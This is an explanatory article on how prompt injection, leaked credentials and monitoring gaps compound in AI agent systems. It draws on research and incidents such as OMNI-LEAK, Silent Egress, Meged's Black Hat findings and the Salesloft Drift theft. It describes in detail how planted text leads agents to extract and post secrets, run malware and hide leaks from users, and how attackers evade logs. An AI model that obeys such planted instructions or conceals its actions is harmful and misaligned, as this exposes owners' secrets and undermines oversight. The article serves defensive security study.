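# How compromised credentials, prompt injection and monitoring gaps compound in AI systems

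## What an AI agent is trusted with, and how one failure leads to another

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer customers and sort incoming requests, and they give the agents access to other systems for that work. This access creates several security risks. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text that the model follows as if the agent's owner had written it. Someone unauthorized can also get hold of a password or key. And the owner's records can omit what happened or attribute it to the wrong person. Each of these is a familiar security problem, but they become harder to contain when one leads to another.

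A software company might let an agent handle its bug reports, which anyone on the internet can file. The agent reads each new report, runs commands on a company machine to reproduce the fault, labels the report and posts a reply. This is an ordinary arrangement, and it resembles the one involved in the 2026 compromise of the coding assistant Cline.

### Model, harness, tools and keys

The model in this assistant only produces text. Given a bug report and some instructions, it may output a request to run the company's tests. Such a request is called a tool call, and it has no effect until the harness acts on it. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that turns its output into actions and holds the approval rules and permissions. The harness runs the tests and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next request. This loop continues until the job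 is done or some limit stops it.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes much the same loop in its definition of an agentic system, and adds the condition that people check the system far less often than it acts. A developer who read every command before it ran would catch many problems, but the company would then gain very little from the assistant.

The damage a bad command can do depends on the permission scope, the set of actions and data available to an agent or a credential. The bug-report assistant is supposed to need only to read the code, run tests and post replies, but its actual scope may be much wider than anyone documented. If the machine it runs on also stores the key the company uses to publish new releases, an agent that can run any command there can probably read that key too.

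Such a key is a credential, meaning anything that proves a right of access. Passwords are also credentials, and so are API keys, the long strings that a service issues to programs so that they can identify themselves with each request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that other programs use.) A service issues an OAuth token after the user approves, on the service's own sign-in page, what a program may do there. The program receives a token limited to those actions, so it never handles the user's password. Most API keys and OAuth tokens work for whoever holds them, including a thief, which makes them secrets, values that must stay hidden from outsiders. Secret extraction means getting a secret out to someone who should not have it.

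Credentials also differ in how long they last. An API key often stays valid until a person revokes it, which can take years. Many OAuth access tokens expire within hours, but they frequently come with a longer-lived token for fetching replacements, so using OAuth doesn't guarantee that access will be brief. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from a software-security company, recommends short-lived credentials that an agent receives only for the current task, because a compromised agent then loses its access quickly. Exposure time runs from the moment an attacker gains a credential or a system until something cuts off the access. Expiry limits exposure time even if nobody notices the theft, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can do before the credential expires.

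Agents also pass credentials around in ways their owners did not plan. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of the agent-security work at the non-profit OWASP, describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. During a handover, the token leaks to a second agent that should have had few rights. An attacker who could not have reached the first agent sends a request to the second, which uses the token to make a private code repository public. Each agent's assigned role is sensible, but the leaked token gives the second agent permissions beyond its role.

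### Why planted text works

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types the text to the model, as a chatbot user might, and indirect if the text is in content the model reads while working. The bug-report assistant is open to indirect injection because its job is to read reports from strangers. A stranger can write part of a report to the agent instead of the developers, without needing a password or breaking into any system.

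The model cannot reliably treat the report as data and the company's instructions as instructions, because it receives them together. Before each step the harness combines the company's instructions, the report and the output of earlier commands into one sequence, and the model computes its next output from all of it. Markers in the sequence label which part came from whom, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the labels are input to the same computation, so they can change how likely an output is but cannot rule it out. Databases once had a comparable weakness, which programmers largely closed by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Current language models have no equivalent separation. Syed and colleagues call it a basic weakness that the models "do not reliably separate trusted instructions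 from untrusted text".

Labelling cannot fully solve the bug-report case, because a good bug report is full of instructions. It might say to open the settings page, change the language and press save twice to trigger a crash. The agent has to follow these steps to reproduce the fault, and a rule to disregard every instruction in a report would prevent that. The model therefore has to judge which instructions belong to the task, and it will sometimes judge wrongly.

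How often an agent falls for prompt injection depends on the model, the harness and the attacker's effort. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues that tested 30 agents with tools on 1,054 cases of indirect injection. An agent built on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in roughly one case in four, and more often when the instruction was given extra emphasis. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so that rate doesn't measure how today's agents perform, but it does show that the weakness was not rare in a capable model of its time.

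### Recording, showing, alerting, responding

A company that describes an agent as monitored can mean any of four things. Suppose that at 2 a.m. the agent runs a command that reads the release key.

Recording a command means adding an entry for it to the audit log, which the company keeps so it can later check who did what and when. Showing it means displaying that entry somewhere a person looks, in a form that person can understand. An alert is a notice sent to somebody when a rule or program flags the entry as suspicious. In a response, a person or an automatic rule ends the matter by revoking the key, stopping the agent, or both.

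A monitoring gap is any point where an action leaves no record, goes unseen, appears under the wrong name or prompts no response. A complete log that nobody reads will help investigators a month later, but until then it doesn't shorten the exposure time. Neither does an alert sent to a mailbox that nobody checks at night. If the assistant works with a developer's own token, the log lists its commands under the developer's name, and a colleague who looks at it sees what appears to be an engineer reading an ordinary file.

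A drop in alerts can mean that less is going wrong or that fewer warnings are getting through. Snyk illustrates this with an invented company whose agents manage its cloud servers. A faulty data source reports that busy servers are running at 3% to 8% of capacity when the true figure is 30% to 80%, so one agent proposes scaling them back and another does it. The overloaded parts of the system can then no longer raise alerts, so alerts fall and a monitoring agent reports success. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible enough, and it applies to attacks as much as to accidents.

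### Cascades and common causes

A cascade is a sequence in which one failure causes the next or makes it more likely. In the bug-report company, planted text might lead the assistant to run a command that exposes the release key, which the attacker could then use to publish a tampered version of the company's product. Without the key, the attacker could still make the assistant misbehave but could not publish the tampered version.

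A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards at once because they depend on the same thing. Suppose the company adds a second agent to check the first one's commands, and both agents run on the same model. Text that misdirects the first agent may well misdirect the checker too. Neither failure causes the other, but both result from a weakness in the shared model, so the second agent adds much less protection than it appears to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that, in groups of agents generally, those that share one model also tend to share its blind spots, and so are less able to correct an error that one of them passes on.

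A cascade and a common cause need different remedies. A company can try to stop a cascade by cutting a link between the failures, for instance by moving the release key to another machine. When two safeguards share a common cause of failure, there is no link between them to cut, so the company has to make them less alike. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine both cases for a fleet of coding agents. A bad update to the AI model the agents share affects the whole fleet, and spreading the work over more agents does not reduce the damage. A poisoned software component spreads through the fleet if shared credentials let each compromised agent reach, on average, more than one other. Both results depend on the mathematical model's assumptions.

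Real systems combine common-cause failures and cascades. If one administrator account controls access to both the audit log and the key store, an attacker who steals that account defeats two safeguards at once, which is a common-cause failure. Any further failures the attacker causes by using the keys are a cascade.

### How OWASP and Hammond and colleagues define cascading failures

The best-known definition of cascading failure is entry ASI08, "Cascading Failures", in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025) published on 9 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, summarises the entry as false signals that pass through automated pipelines "with escalating impact". Slides by Sotiropoulos give a fuller wording from the release candidate,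 in which a single fault or malicious event spreads across interlinked agents and their chained actions amplify the harm. His example does not require an attacker. A detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack, other defence agents accept the alert as authoritative, and their automatic procedures shut down parts of the network.

So ASI08 concerns the spread of a fault, whatever its origin. As Snyk explains, this means a problem confined to one compromised agent normally belongs under another entry. The bug-report chain would start out as ASI01 (planted text changes the agent's goal), then ASI02 (the agent misuses a legitimate tool) and ASI03 (a leaked credential gives access beyond what anyone intended). Sources differ on how far it must spread before it also counts as ASI08. Microsoft paraphrases the entry as a fault that spreads across "agents, tools, and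 workflows" and has system-wide impact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise requires system-wide harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of documented agent failures, requires only that the fault spread beyond its origin, across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet.

In the registry, 350 of the 451 records within the scope of OWASP's list carry more than one code. This suggests that one failure may lead to another but doesn't establish it, because two codes on a record show only that two mechanisms were present. The registry uses the codes as a search index and does not present them as estimates of risk.

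In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe under "Cascading Security Failures" how a localised attack on a system of many agents can end in catastrophe for the whole system. They say such cascades are hard to repair because it can be difficult to find out which component has failed, and because weak authentication makes it easier for an attacker to pose as somebody else. Both problems are monitoring gaps. Their classic example is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. They also cite early experiments in which similar attacks worked on networks of language-model agents, though they call that evidence preliminary.

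Hammond and colleagues treat correlated failures separately. Agents trained in the same way may fail together, and shared tools and dependencies make that more likely. These are common-cause failures, but Hammond and colleagues also discuss in the same place how small faults add up through feedback between agents, which is closer to a cascade.

Both definitions assume several agents, which is too narrow for compromised credentials. A single agent that can run commands on a machine where a key is stored is enough to start a chain of failures, because the chain continues through the systems that the key opens, and those may contain no AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* holds that a wrong output produces an isolated error in a single-agent system but can set off a chain in a group. That is fair for a mistaken summary or a bad calculation, but not for an agent with this kind of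 access.

### Six links

Prompt injection, compromised credentials and monitoring gaps can each contribute to the other two. The table explains how each of these six links can occur, but they are not necessarily common.

| First failure | What it can bring on | How |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Compromised credential | Planted text leads the agent to read a secret and send it where the attacker can collect it. |
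| Compromised credential | Prompt injection | A stolen credential lets the attacker write into sources that the agent reads and its owner trusts. |
| Prompt injection | Monitoring gap | Planted text leads the agent to disable a log, or to act through permitted tools so that the entries look routine. |
| Monitoring gap | Prompt injection | Planted text that nobody notices stays in place and works again. |
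| Compromised credential | Monitoring gap | The attacker's actions appear under the owner's name, and a powerful credential may also allow changes to the log. |
| Monitoring gap | Compromised credential | Without an alert a stolen key stays valid, and a log that contains secrets exposes them to anyone who can read it. |

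## From planted text to misused tools to extracted secrets

A stranger can steal the release key through the bug-report assistant only if five things happen in order. The stranger's text reaches the model, the model treats it as part of its task, the harness runs the command the model generates, the command returns the key, and the key leaves the company. The theft fails if any step fails, but a different person or program controls each step, often through a setting that somebody chose months earlier for an unrelated reason.

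### From a bug report to a stolen key

The text reaches the model because whoever set up the workflow chose which events start the agent and what the harness then gives the model to read. At the bug-report company, any new report starts the agent. The company could instead run it only on reports from known accounts, or have an employee look at each report first, but it would then lose much of the speed it wanted the agent for.

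Owners can also overlook a place where planted text can enter a system. In a demonstration covered in OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, the researcher Aonan Guan, working with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, put an instruction in the title of a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied link previews. Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any web address that comes up in a conversation and add the page's title and description to the model's input. Users may not see text planted there, because they may not have asked for the page and browsers don't normally display the description.

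At this point, no rule outside the model checks whether the task it takes from the text is one the company wanted. Stricter instructions help somewhat. Lan and colleagues ran one attack 30 times against a small model, and it sent data to the attacker every time. When they added a firm instruction to treat web content as data, it did so 20 times. Tagging the web text as untrusted made no difference on its own, and with both measures in place the attack still succeeded 17 times.

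Suppose the model now asks to read a file. The harness checks the request against its approval rules, which cover the commands that may run, the folders they may touch and when a person must approve. The vendor and the company each wrote some of these rules before this bug report existed. Reading a file changes nothing on the machine, so sensible rules may well allow it. A rule that confined the agent to the project's folder would block the request if the key were stored elsewhere. A person might also block it, but Lan and colleagues doubt that this works at scale, because approving every network request by hand removes much of the benefit of automation and users usually can't tell a genuine technical check from an invented one.

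What the command can steal depends on the operating system's permissions and on what the company keeps on that machine. If the release key is stored elsewhere, the attacker doesn't get it, even if the planted text misleads the agent. But the company can't remove every secret from the machine, because an agent usually needs its own key to call the model. That was the key that leaked in Guan's demonstration.

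Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, an agent that checks proposed code changes, posted its own API key in an ordinary comment on the pull request, so Guan needed no server to collect it. The same injection worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Network rules can stop a machine from contacting unknown addresses, but they have to let the agent post its replies, since that is what the company runs it for. To prevent this kind of leak, the company would have to search each reply for secrets or have a person read it before posting it.

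### The confused deputy

Security engineers call the program in the middle of this chain a confused deputy, because someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system's accounting files. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed the write, which overwrote the billing records.

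The bug-report assistant is in the same position as that compiler. The stranger has no right to read the release key, but the assistant does, so the permission check succeeds when the assistant makes the request. Protecting the key with a password wouldn't help if the assistant also held the password.

Lan and colleagues point out that in the classic case the program is unclear about whom it is acting for, whereas an agent can be acting for the right person and still get wrong what that person wants, because a request to fetch a page and an instruction inside the page both arrive as text. That makes the usual remedy hard to apply. Hardy's compiler should have used the user's rights whenever it acted on the user's request, and by the same logic the assistant should use a stranger's rights to run any command that originates in a bug report. But the harness can't tell from the model's output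 which commands originated there. As future work, Lan and colleagues suggest marking untrusted text as it enters and passing the mark on to every tool call it influences, but they did not test this.

### Willison's three conditions

An owner needs a way to judge an agent without predicting what attackers will write. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, offers one by listing three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it takes in content an attacker could control, and it can communicate outward. The bug-report assistant meets all three. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, even if the model follows every planted instruction it reads.

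The test is useful mainly because its answers depend on the agent's set-up rather than on how clever the model is. Besides obvious cases such as sending email and opening web pages, outward communication includes posting a public comment, as Guan's demonstration showed, and writing to a table that outsiders can read.

The conditions apply to the whole system, not only to each agent. One agent might read private data and untrusted text but have no way to send anything out, while another can send email but has no access to the data. If the first can ask the second for help, the system meets all three conditions even though neither agent does alone. The test also covers only theft, and an agent with no outward channel can still delete files or install something harmful.

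### Approvals that combine into a leak

Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, found much the same problem with approval rules, which can together allow a leak even when each rule is sound. He tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own code repositories, using their default settings. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* gives his account of the work, which Novee presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

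In the basic pattern, an agent reads a pull request that looks like a bug report, picks out some commands, gets approval to run them and posts their output in the discussion. Nobody looks at the exchange until the next morning. One rule allows the commands because they only read data and can't damage anything, and another publishes their output by default. Publishing is safe only if the output contains no secrets, but the first rule lets commands read files that do, because reading is harmless when the results stay private. Together, the two rules can publish any file the agent is able to read.

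This matters most where no person checks each step, and vendors are making that more common. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, notes that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which the coding agent acts without asking the user about each action, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Meged's work on Anthropic's agent went through several rounds. According to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, the researchers used a planted GitHub issue to run commands on the machine, read arbitrary files and take credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's own service. Anthropic paid for the findings and patched each one. Meged told Help Net Security that every patch showed him where the boundary had moved and so where to look next. By the final round, he said, he was recovering secrets without connecting to an attacker's server or leaving anything in the logs.

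The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) is the public record of one of these flaws. Claude Code had approved an entire website in advance, including the parts that strangers control, so requests to that site skipped both the permission prompt and the operator's tool restrictions. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163. The record rates the severity at 6.0 out of 10 (medium) and lists no known exploitation as of June 2026. Underhill's headline calls the flaws in all three vendors' agents critical. That is hard to reconcile with this score, although the score covers only this flaw and not the earlier findings.

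In *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), Google describes two weaknesses in Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. When the agent ran with no person present, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, even if the folder contained a stranger's proposed changes. In the mode that approves actions automatically, it also ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands, so an operator who allowed one harmless command in effect allowed any command. Google rated the problem 10.0, the maximum severity, and credited Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security along with Meged.

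Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI has enforced the list and required the operator to declare a folder trusted. Google warned that the change would stop some existing workflows from working properly, which suggests that many people depended on the old behaviour. Operators whose workflows handle text from strangers are supposed to harden them according to Google's guidance and then set the same variable used to mark a safe folder as trusted, so the variable doesn't prove that anyone did the hardening.

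At OpenAI the weak point was AGENTS.md, a file that gives standing instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent. In a workflow with several stages that share a folder, planted text could cause one stage to write to that file, and the next stage would load the result as trusted instructions. The attacker's text could therefore outlast the run that first read it. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input. Underhill reports that the researchers warned that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

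Meged generally recommends checking trust again when something is used. A harness that labels a command "read-only" early on shouldn't rely on that label when deciding whether to publish the output. He advises owners to follow everything the agent produces to its next stage and ask whether that stage has wider access, or a wider audience, than the approval assumed. OpenAI's separation of stages fits this advice well. Anthropic corrected one over-broad approval, which closed one route but left the early labels in place elsewhere.

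Novee has a commercial interest in such findings, but the vendors' fixes and advisories are good evidence that the flaws were real. Help Net Security goes too far in reporting that any organisation running one of these agents out of the box "carries the same exposure". That may have been true of the defaults Meged tested, but not necessarily of versions with the fixes.

### Leaks that the answer does not reveal

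Lan and colleagues at eBay tested how often a user could notice a theft by reading the agent's answer. They built an assistant on qwen2.5:7b, a small model run on their own equipment, and placed made-up sensitive data directly in its input. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The planted text was in the page's body, title, description or link text, and the assistant reached the page either directly or through redirects. The text told the model to send the data out either in one request or in four pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

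In 423 of the trials with planted text (88%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. In 95% of these successful attacks, the assistant's answer to the user gave no sign of the leak. The assistant never contacted the attacker's server in 120 trials with ordinary pages, so the planted text caused the requests.

Splitting the data across requests made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. Averaged over page positions and delivery routes, about 99% of single-request runs reached the attacker, compared with 77% of split runs. The first request contained sensitive data in 97% of single-request runs but only 26% of split runs, so a filter that examines requests one at a time has much less to find. The 88% covers both kinds of run and counts any request that reached the server, so it is not the rate at which whole secrets were stolen.

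The set-up also made the attack easy. The secret was already in the model's input, so the agent didn't have to find it or get permission to read it, and the instructions from the agent's owner contained little except how to call tools. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also call their rates a lower bound because the planted texts were simple. The easy set-up would raise the rate and the simple texts would lower it, so the 88% is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The 95% probably carries over to other systems somewhat better, because a model of any size can make a tool call without mentioning it in the answer.

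### Leaks through an orchestrating agent

In Lan and colleagues' experiment, one agent did everything. Companies increasingly divide such work among specialised agents, with an orchestrator that receives the user's request and passes parts of it to them. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one planted text could travel through such a system. Its orchestrator had two agents, one that looked things up in an employee database and one that sent email. The database had a public table and a private table, which contained the employees' social security numbers and was accessible only to privileged users.

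That access control worked as intended. An attacker who used the system directly got nothing, because the database agent could not read the private table on the attacker's behalf. So the attacker planted text in the public table. When a privileged user later asked an innocent question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read the planted text while acting with that user's rights. If the attack succeeded, the agent fetched the private numbers and passed them to the orchestrator with a request to send them on, and the email agent sent them. The database agent was a confused deputy, and the system as a whole met Willison's three conditions even though the database agent could not send email.

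Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knows the database's layout and one for an attacker who doesn't. They ran each version ten times with every combination of five innocent questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the right data arrived at the right address. The table gives the average number of user queries per successful theft, as a range over the three database sizes.

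| Model running every agent | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| gpt-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no theft | No theft |
| claude-sonnet-4 | No theft | No theft |

Hiding the layout slowed the attacks but did not stop them. For gpt-4.1-mini, even the harder version succeeded about once in every seven to nine queries. The size of the database made no consistent difference.

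claude-sonnet-4 did less well when it served as the orchestrator and gpt-4.1-mini ran the other agents. The attacker then got the data about once in every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, which no longer looked suspicious when it reached the orchestrator. With the roles reversed, the highest rate was one theft in 84 queries, and four of the six conditions had none. The model that first reads the untrusted text may therefore matter more than the orchestrator, although Naik and colleagues tested only this one pair.

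The goal of the attack mattered too. In a version without an email agent, the planted text was an instruction to copy the private data into the public table. This time claude-sonnet-4 did leak when an orchestrator and a database agent worked together, between once in 78 and once in 500 queries depending on database size. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that its safety training had covered suspicious emails more thoroughly than suspicious copying.

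Whether adding an orchestrator made leaks more common depended on the model. With gpt-4.1, the same copying attack succeeded about once in 167 to 250 queries against the database agent alone, and about once in 42 to 63 with an orchestrator. With gemini-2.5-flash, the orchestrator made leaks slightly rarer. An owner who has tested an agent alone therefore can't assume much about how it will behave with other agents.

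These attacks also interfered with ordinary use more than the ones on the eBay assistant did. With the largest database and an attacker who knew the layout, gpt-4.1 answered 92% of the innocent questions correctly without planted text but only about 62% with it. A user might notice that something was wrong, even without guessing the cause.

### Commands that arrive from another agent

The paraphrasing in OMNI-LEAK removed clues that might have warned the next agent. An earlier experiment, from July 2025, suggests that an agent may also be less cautious about a request simply because another agent sends it. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models in three situations. In the first, the attacker typed the malicious instruction directly to an agent. In the second, the attacker hid it in a document that the agent retrieved. In the third, the attacker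 hid it in a document read by one agent, which could pass the command to a second agent with terminal access. The aim was to run malware on a test machine, not to steal a secret, but an attacker who controls a machine can usually read the secrets on it.

Seventeen of the 18 models ran the malware at least once when the attacker typed the instruction, 15 did so when it came from a document, and all 18 did so when it came through another agent. In the two situations that involved documents, every model that ran the malware also gave the user a correct answer. Three models (Gemini-2.5-pro, llama3.3:70b and llama4:16x17b) refused the instruction when it came from a document but followed it when it came through another agent.

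These results are the shares of models labeled vulnerable. People often quote them as 94.4%, 83.3% and 100%, which makes them look like attack success rates. Each model faced up to 18 attempts in each situation, from six versions of the attack with up to three runs each, and a single success was enough to label it vulnerable. If the attempts were independent and each had only a 5% chance of success, a model would have about a 60% chance of being labeled vulnerable.

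Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust requests from other agents more than requests from people, but their design doesn't quite isolate that effect. The second agent's only role was to carry out the instructions it received, and the command reached it without the surrounding text that might have raised suspicion. Either could explain why it complied, whoever sent the command. The practical consequence for a company is much the same, since real systems also have agents whose job is to do what other agents ask. The remedy depends on the cause, though. If the missing context is to blame, the company can pass it along with the command, whereas a bias towards other agents would probably need different training.

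### What the success rates measure

Measurements of this kind usually start from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It has 97 tasks, such as handling email and online banking, and 629 security tests that pair a task with a planted instruction. The best-performing agents of the time followed the planted instruction in fewer than a quarter of cases, and in about 8% once a separate program screened for attacks. Those figures are now out of date. The later experiments are dated too, since their newest models are from mid-2025, and their results don't show how often a model of late 2026 would follow a planted instruction.

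It isn't clear whether newer models should be more or less vulnerable. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models might be more vulnerable, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better. The OMNI-LEAK results don't support this as a general rule, since gpt-4.1-mini leaked several times as often as the larger gpt-4.1.

The meaning of any such rate also depends on whether the attacker could adapt by changing the text after seeing it fail. In all three experiments, the researchers wrote their attacks in advance and did not tailor them to a model that resisted. Claude-sonnet-4 withstood 3,000 runs of the email attack, but those runs repeated ten ideas in two versions each, and a determined attacker would go on to try others. Meged did adapt, and he kept finding ways into Anthropic's agent after each patch. His published account gives no count of failed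 attempts, so it shows that a persistent attacker could get through but not how many attempts he needed.

A benchmark rate also applies only when the planted text is already there. For a deployed agent, the chance of a theft depends too on how often attackers try, whether their text reaches the model, what secrets the agent can access and which outward channels the harness leaves open. A company could lose nothing running gpt-4.1-mini with no private data within reach, but lose a great deal from a single failure of a far more resistant model that can reach its release key.

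The risk also grows with use. Naik and colleagues calculate that at one success in 500 queries, a company of 100 people could leak sensitive data within five days. This assumes that each person makes about one query a day, which gives a roughly 63% chance of at least one leak in that time. It also assumes that all 100 people have access to the private table and that their queries encounter the planted text as often as those in the experiment did. In most companies far fewer people would have that access, so a leak would take longer. But the planted text stays in the table until somebody finds it, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything more in the meantime.

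## What a stolen credential opens

Once the release key has left the bug-report company, the agent that leaked it hardly matters. The damage depends on what the key permits, how long it keeps working, whether it works from the thief's own computer, and which other secrets the thief can find with it. The company decided most of this when it created the key, probably without thinking about theft.

### Scope, lifetime and place of use

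The scope of a credential's permissions limits what a thief can do with it directly. A key that can only publish one product doesn't expose customer records, and a read-only key to those records doesn't let anyone change them. But scopes tend to be wide, because working out the narrowest one takes time and a narrow scope can break a program when its job changes.

The right to create credentials needs particular care, because revoking a stolen credential doesn't necessarily cancel the ones attackers have made since. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a suspected North Korean group's intrusions into companies' internal code repositories. The attackers generated new GitHub access tokens and named them after Microsoft's Copilot assistant so that they would blend in. A company cleaning up after a theft therefore also has to look for credentials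 it never meant to issue.

A short credential lifetime helps less than owners might hope, because a thief can do a lot in a day. In another of the cases Google reported, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours before someone revoked them. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, handled several such thefts in 2026. Fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases reached $1 million before the abuse stopped. At $100,000 a day, a stolen token that expired after eight hours would still have cost its owner about $33,000.

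Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* cites a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that static API keys and long-lived bearer tokens, which work for any holder, don't prove who is presenting them. A service can make a stolen token useless on the thief's own computer by accepting it only from listed network addresses, or only with a proof made with a second key that never leaves the owner's machine. Neither check helps much if the thief is working from a machine that the service accepts, as attackers often are once they have broken into a company's cloud servers.

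### Counting what one token leads to

The secrets a credential gives access to are harder to judge than its scope, but a graph makes them easier to see. Each system and each credential is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if holding the first gives access to the second. A thief who starts with one credential can eventually get into every system and obtain every credential that the arrows lead to, directly or through other points. Security engineers call this set the blast radius.

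Suppose a company's website chat tool holds a token for the ticket system where support staff keep customers' requests for help. Two old tickets contain cloud keys that someone pasted in while fixing a fault. One key opens the customer database, and the other belongs to an abandoned, empty test account. A thief with the chat tool's token can read the tickets, find both keys and open the database. A review of the token's permissions would have found only its access to the ticket system, because the token itself has no rights over the database.

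The company can remove any one of these connections and count again.

| Connection removed | What the token still leads to | Count |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ticket system, key A, key B, database | 4 |
| Key A to the database | Ticket system, key A, key B | 3 |
| Ticket system to key A | Ticket system, key B | 2 |
| Token to the ticket system | Nothing | 0 |

The count doesn't measure harm. Cutting key A off from the database lowers the count only from four to three, even though the database is the most valuable thing in the example. Cutting off the token altogether gives the lowest count but also stops the chat tool from working. Deleting key A from the ticket has almost no downside, but it only helps if nobody has already copied the key.

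If key B also opened the database, removing key A's connection to it would leave the count at four, because the thief would use key B instead. The company would then have to cut both connections to the database, or cut the connection that both paths share, between the token and the ticket system. It might limit the token to tickets opened in the past week, which would keep the chat tool useful and put most old secrets out of reach.

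Real graphs are much larger, and their owners usually know only part of them. A company can list the connections it set up on purpose, but it may not know about the arrow from the ticket system to key A, which exists because one person pasted one line of text. Some arrows involve no stored secret. OpenID Connect, for example, lets a cloud provider accept a signed statement from a build service (which assembles and tests software) and issue a temporary credential in return. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who controls the right job on the build service can request the temporary credential. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a case in which attackers abused this kind of trust and moved from a developer's own machine to full administrator access in the cloud, all in less than 72 hours. They used language models to automate the search for credentials.

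### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, which owns it, let those companies connect it to Salesforce, where many of them keep their sales and support records. The connections relied on OAuth tokens, so one supplier held credentials for the Salesforce accounts of many unrelated businesses.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of how attackers exploited this. From about 8 August until at least 18 August 2025, a group that Google calls UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens to query customers' Salesforce data. It first counted the records of accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then retrieved the details of active users and exported large volumes of data, with support cases in batches of up to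 10,000. Larsen told SecurityWeek (*Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign*, 2025) that a Python tool automated the theft for each organisation.

Google judged that the group mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the records, the attackers searched them for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Identifiers for long-term Amazon keys all start with the same four letters, so an ordinary text search will find them. Larsen and colleagues advised victims to run the same searches on their own records. Cloudflare, an internet-services company whose support cases the attackers copied, did so and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and reported no sign that anyone had misused them.

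The attackers searched their own copy of the data, so a victim's logs could show which records the attackers had exported but not which secrets they had found. The only safe course was to replace every secret in those records.

The group also deleted its query jobs, the entries that Salesforce keeps for the exports a user has run, so an administrator who checked only the job list might have seen nothing wrong. The deletion did not affect the logs, and Google told victims to check them for evidence of what the group had taken. Apparently the stolen tokens let the group delete the jobs but not alter the logs. The intact logs let victims investigate afterwards but did not stop the export, which ran for at least ten days.

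Larsen and colleagues published 20 network addresses from the campaign, and 18 of them were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A website chat tool has no obvious reason to connect through Tor, so these connections were a sign that could have been noticed. A rule that accepted the tokens only from Drift's own servers would have blocked the requests sent through Tor, although the attackers might then have found another way in. Salesloft later reported, based on Mandiant's investigation, that the attackers had been inside its GitHub account between March and June and had then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment, where they obtained the tokens. From there, they could perhaps have sent requests that looked like Drift's own.

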